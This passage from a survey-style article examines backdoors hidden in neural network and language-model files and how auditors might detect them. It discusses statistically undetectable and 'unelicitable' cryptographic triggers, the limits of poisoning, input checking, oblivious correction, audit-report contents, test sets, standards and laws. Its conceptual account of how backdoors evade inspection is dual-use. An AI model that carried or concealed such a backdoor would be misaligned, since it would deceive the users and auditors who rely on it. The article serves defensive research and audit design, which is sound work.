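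"Statistically undetectable" means that even unlimited computing power would barely help an examiner tell a backdoored model from an honest one. How much it could help depends on how far the first layer shrinks the data. If the layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the possible difference between honest and backdoored models grows roughly with the square root of *m/n*, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that an examiner can always tell them apart. The network in Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a square root of 0.57 even before the other factors in the formula, so the proof may guarantee little for a network of that shape. They leave the exact figure to future work.

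In a separate test on a single layer that turned 100 numbers into 10, the secret change moved the output by only 0.00000000016. The best of three algorithms that searched without the secret found a change that moved it by 0.03. A backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable, though the researchers think finding it may still be impractical.

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues hide backdoors in some neural networks and language models using a powerful but impractical method of making programs unreadable. In that work, even models without backdoors must contain unreadable circuits. Ordinary models have no reason to contain such a circuit, so an auditor would probably notice one.

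### Triggers that defenders cannot recover

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They call the backdoor "unelicitable", meaning that even a defender who can read all the weights can't feasibly recover the trigger condition or find an input that activates it. An audit that looks only for unusual operations could easily miss such a backdoor. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would show that they had changed, but not what the change does.

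Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers can't get cryptographic protection from detection by poisoning labels alone. Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will also fail.

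Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker and defender each had 10,000 examples of triggers. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One number in the list is large enough | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct |
| A calculation on all 16 numbers with secret multipliers | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct |

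In practice, the defender's main difficulty is getting the labelled examples. Kaneko also tried collecting them with Piccolo, an existing trigger-search method. For triggers made of up to eight pieces of text, the defender could still recover the rule, though usually with more examples. With ten pieces, most runs failed to recover it within the limit of 10,000 examples.

Kaneko's argument does not weaken the result of Draguns and colleagues, because they wrote their condition straight into the weights instead of teaching it to the model through examples. An attacker who edits a graph file can also write the condition directly, so an auditor can take little reassurance from the argument.

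### Checking inputs and correcting answers

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance could check each input as it arrives. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that does this, although an attacker who knew about it could adapt. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how far this approach can go in principle.

Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game in which the attacker first chooses a function, and an input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker has to change the function's answer on the trigger while leaving nearly all its other answers alone. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger has to be random because attackers who could choose their own would find it too easy to hide.

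An efficient defence exists for any type of function that can be learned efficiently from examples. For small decision trees with inputs drawn uniformly at random, the check takes only as long as running the tree once. But if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. A large model graph can contain such a circuit, so under the same assumption no efficient detector could catch every possible trigger in every graph. This worst-case result does not show how well detectors could do on ordinary networks.

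Another approach is to correct a model's answers without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program for addition and subtraction that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and has the program work out three simpler sums:

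```
20 + 7     = 27
30 - 7     = 23
27 + 23    = 50
```

The program never receives the original question, so an error planted on "20 + 30" has no effect. One of the three steps could still go wrong, but this should happen in fewer than half of attempts. If the user repeats the calculation many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

The method needs no access to the graph or the weights, so it can work even on an undetectable backdoor. But it needs a task with a suitable mathematical form. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and some yes-or-no tasks, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. They don't cover chatbots, whose users have no comparable way to split a question into random parts and combine the answers.

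## What a defensible audit standard would require

An auditor's verdict on a graph file is of little use to others unless they can check how the auditor reached it. They need to know the file examined, what it was compared with, the tool and rules used, and the result. There seems to be no published standard for such audits. Researchers have proposed or tried most of the parts a standard would need, but have tested few of them on deliberately altered graph files.

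### What an audit report has to record

Here is an invented report on a small language model:

```
files          model.onnx 3f9a...    weights.bin c07e...
reference      publisher's signed export 51d0...
input sizes    8 requests of 128 tokens
software       runtime name and version
check 1        graph diff, tool version 2.3
   result      complete: 4 differences, listed and explained
check 2        pattern scan, rules of 1 November 2026
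   result      incomplete: 1 custom operator not supported
   error rates not measured
```

The reference needs a hash as well as the audited files, because nobody can repeat a comparison with a file they can't identify.

A defensible audit would record the software version, because the same file can be blocked by one version and run code under another. Keras has a setting called safe mode that restricts what a model file can do while it loads. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras silently ignored this setting for files in an older format until version 3.11.3. People also update slowly. After Keras 3.9.0 came out with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. ONNX files are less exposed to this kind of attack, but the runtime still supplies the code behind each operator, so its version matters too.

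Scanning rules also change. Protect AI added rules for Keras files after Digregorio and colleagues' first finding became public. A file that passed a scan before that update might still fail under the new rules, and readers can tell which rules were applied only if the report gives the rules' date.

A third party can rerun a check made with the Batch Isolation Checker, a tool for proving that users in a batch can't affect one another, because Küchler and colleagues published its code. The TrojAI programme went further and required teams to package their detectors in a standard form so that others could still run them after the competition. To rerun an old check, the user of a commercial scanner usually has to rely on the vendor to keep the old version and its rules.

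### Published requirements and the evidence for them

Childress and colleagues recommend comparing each exported file with a specification of the intended architecture. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues go further, arguing that because so many architectures are well known, a supplier should have to justify any departure from them, and a buyer can verify the network's definition fairly easily on delivery. Childress and colleagues are much less confident that inspection would reveal hidden logic.

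The disagreement is mostly about what tools and reference files the buyer has. If the buyer reads the definition by eye, the user studies by Langford and colleagues and by Briglia and colleagues support the pessimists, since most participants missed the backdoors even after a warning. Software that compares the file with an exact reference should do far better. But Reese and colleagues report no test of either method, and their argument is of little help if the architecture is new or a converter has rewritten the graph.

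Küchler and colleagues want companies to check every variant they deploy. A model offered at three levels of precision and four input sizes would need 12 checks. Their tool takes under 30 minutes per check, so it would finish in less than six hours, but a person reviewing the flagged nodes in all 12 graphs would need much longer.

They also think that the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to formats such as ONNX or host modified versions. Code review may deter a rogue employee at a leading AI company, but a converted file on a public site gets little scrutiny. If they are right, a standard that applied only to the original developers would miss the most likely source of attacks.

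A defensible standard would also require audit reports to distinguish files that a tool couldn't analyse from files in which it found nothing. Digregorio and colleagues ask model-sharing sites for clearer labels to make this distinction, and Lan and colleagues have already recorded the two outcomes separately in tests of pickle and PyTorch files.

Finally, a report should give the tool's error rates and name the files on which somebody measured them. The number of test files matters a great deal for rare attacks. Suppose a tool raises no false alarms on a set of harmless files. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, and standard statistics gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

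| Harmless files tested, none flagged | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 136,000 | 0.0022% |

The first row roughly matches one of TrojAI's language-model tests, which had 12 models, if half of them were clean. The last row shows the false-alarm rate at which half of a scanner's alarms would be real if five of Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories were malicious. These limits also assume that the test files resemble the ones the tool will scan in use.

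### Reproducible builds

Childress and colleagues refer readers to a detailed checklist for reproducible builds, but the part of their survey that they point to is a list of research directions. Four of these would help someone trying to show that a file came from a particular source:

1. Build the file so that the same source always gives the same bytes, and record each step in a chain of hashes.
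2. Capture the whole software environment, so that someone else can repeat the build.
3. Compare the graph before and after each stage of compilation, and flag any new operations.
4. Test the compiler itself by diverse double-compiling.

The fourth method checks for a compiler that inserts malicious code into new copies of itself, so that recompiling it from clean source code doesn't help. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler very probably corresponds to its source code. Childress and colleagues describe this as a way to confirm that a deployed program matches an audited graph, but that also requires building the model with the compiler that passed the test.

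A standard that required identical bytes would reject some honest publishers, because TensorFlow's SavedModel format doesn't reliably produce the same bytes for the same model. The standard could require matching structural hashes instead, but its writers would have to agree on which differences to ignore.

Childress and colleagues also suggest attaching a proof to each stage of compilation, and describing the graph and the chip's design in a single mathematical model so that software can check one against the other. They present both as research goals, and neither is ready for auditors to use.

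### What the existing test sets contain

A standard that asks for error rates needs a set of files on which to measure them. Childress and colleagues report that the 2024 TrojAI round, which they call Round 15, included structural backdoors. They describe it as the first public benchmark to distribute ONNX files with hidden branches and without poisoned weights. If this description is accurate, auditors could already use the round as a test set for inserted logic.

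In TrojAI's own records, Reese and colleagues state that all the trojans they describe are changes to a model's weights. They deliberately leave out architectural backdoors, reasoning that a buyer could find these more easily. Their list of 27 datasets includes image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and reinforcement learning agents, but no set of altered graphs.

Childress and colleagues' claim about Round 15 is almost certainly a mistake. The list doesn't number the rounds, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests, labels a set of object detectors from February 2023 as Round 13 in its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023). If the rounds are numbered by date, Round 15 would be one of two sets from August 2023. One contains agents trained by trial and error. The other contains models that find answers in a text, and NIST describes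 some of these models as poisoned with a known trigger. Childress and colleagues also contradict their claim in two tables, where they call TrojAI's coverage of structural backdoors "minimal" and write that it has no multi-branch or compiler-level attacks.

Their survey gives this picture of the other collections:

| Collection | Main contents | Structural backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Image models with poisoned data or altered weights | A few simple ones, each in a single layer |
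| NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenge | Models with backdoors in the weights | None |
| BackdoorLLM | Language models with backdoors planted by prompts or further training | None |
| TrojanZoo | Image models | The survey contradicts itself |

Childress and colleagues write in one place that TrojanZoo records exactly which parts of each graph are malicious, and in another that it has no structural attacks. The second description fits better with their remark that no mainstream collection has detailed labels for structural backdoors. Researchers have mostly used small sets of their own, such as Bober-Irizar and colleagues' roughly 20 versions of one image classifier. Bajcsy and Bros have built a web-based simulator in which people can plant such backdoors and defend against them. It is useful for learning but is not a collection of realistic files.

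Childress and colleagues propose filling the gap with files from public sites, using models that Protect AI's scanner has flagged, including 57 suspect ONNX graphs, and the 269 files in which Küchler and colleagues found possible leaks between users. Neither set of files would provide good examples of inserted logic. The flags are unconfirmed, so a test that counted the flagged graphs as malicious would reward other scanners for agreeing with Protect AI. The leaks in the 269 files seem accidental, so those files could test whether a tool finds leaks but not whether it finds attacks.

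TrojAI is still a good example of how to run such a test. NIST released one set of models for teams to learn from and kept a second set on its own computers, where it ran each team's detector without an internet connection. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the hidden set by watching its score. NIST used a third set, also hidden, to measure how much of this tuning had occurred. A vendor that tests its own scanner on its own files lacks these safeguards.

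The programme also showed that clean models matter as much as malicious ones. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue, because detectors often reacted to a model's ordinary mistakes. The test team therefore made its models as accurate as possible, and as hard to fool with crafted inputs as was reasonable. A test set of graph files would likewise need harmless models with parallel paths, such as image upscalers, or it would make a scanner look better than it is.

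Childress and colleagues want a new round of attacks every year, since tools become tuned to a fixed test. They would also run every model through several optimisers, because a detector that works on the original file may fail on an optimised version.

### Standards and laws

Existing standards and laws are mostly about where a file came from or how a developer manages risk:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
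|---|---|---|
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | Nobody; voluntary | Evidence of how and from what source somebody built a file |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Nobody by themselves | A standard inventory of a product's components, which can include AI models |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Nobody; voluntary | A process for finding and managing risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that choose certification | A management system for AI |
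| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) | Nobody by itself | Basic security measures for AI, including published hashes of model components |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Providers of high-risk AI systems, among others | Risk management, documentation and resistance to attacks |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, with most duties starting in December 2027 | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Secure design, handling of vulnerabilities and an inventory of software components |

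None of these describes how to check the operations in a graph file, but several would make an audit easier. A SLSA record can identify the build process and source code, which an auditor needs to export the model again. A CycloneDX inventory has a field that names the model's architecture, such as ResNet-50, which could help the auditor choose a reference. But a company could follow both fully and still publish a backdoored graph if the backdoor was already in the source code.

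ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest standard to misread because organisations can be certified against it. The certificate covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, and an auditor can award it without examining any model files.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing inserted logic. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including the poisoning of training data and pre-trained models. A regulator could reasonably count inserted logic among these attacks, but the Act doesn't say how to look for it. Childress and colleagues made the same point in 2025, writing that the Act requires companies to document risks but doesn't require anyone to vouch for a model's architecture. They also say that NIST's framework requires records of a model's origin, but the framework is voluntary.

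They want regulators to require an inspection of a model's internal structure before approving products such as self-driving cars or medical devices. They also want clearer rules on liability. If a customer discovers hidden logic, it may be unclear whether the model's supplier, the compiler's maker or a library's maintainer is at fault. An audit report that identified the file at each stage would help settle this by showing where the logic first appeared.

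### Whether to require scans now

There is a reasonable case for making people scan models before anyone has perfected the tools. Scans are cheap, and even an imperfect one can stop a careless attacker. Scanners can also make up for one another's mistakes. In Digregorio and colleagues' test on Hugging Face, Protect AI caught a malicious Keras file that JFrog missed, and JFrog caught another that Protect AI missed. Hugging Face's combined labels for all 11 test files were:

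| Files | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers chose these files to probe weaknesses, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary uploads. The malicious files also attacked the computer that loaded them, not the model's predictions.

The argument against a compulsory scan is that people may relax too much when they see a reassuring label. Digregorio and colleagues' survey of 53 people also asked how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried that the file could run arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. Yet Google's security team had told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that the name was perhaps a poor choice. A scan that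 ended in the word "Passed" could well have a similar effect.

Whether a standard should require a scan depends on the scan. The Batch Isolation Checker proves a definite property with modest overhead, so a standard could reasonably require it wherever a server processes different users' requests together. Scanners that search for architectural backdoors have no published error rates. A rule that made sites block every file these scanners flag would remove harmless models, and no one would know how many attacks it stopped. If the rule required only a scan, developers could satisfy it with a tool that found nothing. It makes more sense to require vendors to measure these scanners' error rates first.

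Reese and colleagues recommend that an independent certification body, or an organisation's own team of testers, examine models before anyone uses them in critical systems. They also want other safeguards, such as filtering and monitoring while the model runs. Childress and colleagues also favour independent certification, by accredited firms like those that already certify ordinary software. But a certifier needs an agreed test, and nobody has built one for inserted logic. Digregorio and colleagues advise treating scanners only as a first line of defence, which is easier to do today.

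### What a passed audit could claim

An auditor can already make some precise claims about a graph file, provided that each one names the check behind it:

| Completed check | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|
| Signature on all the files | "These are the files that the named publisher signed." |
| Full graph diff with no differences | "This graph has the same operations, connections, attributes and constants as the named reference." |
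| Batch Isolation Checker | "With 8 requests of 128 tokens, the graph doesn't let one user's input affect another user's output." |
| Pattern scan | "Version 2.3 of this tool finished its scan and found no match for its rules of 1 November 2026." |

The third claim is the strongest about the graph itself, because it needs no reference and covers every input of that size. Küchler and colleagues could have made this claim for the 361 files that passed their check, each at its own fixed input size. The report should also state what the proof assumes about the compiler and the server.

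The fourth is the weakest because it includes no error rates, but it shows which rules the tool applied and that the scan finished.
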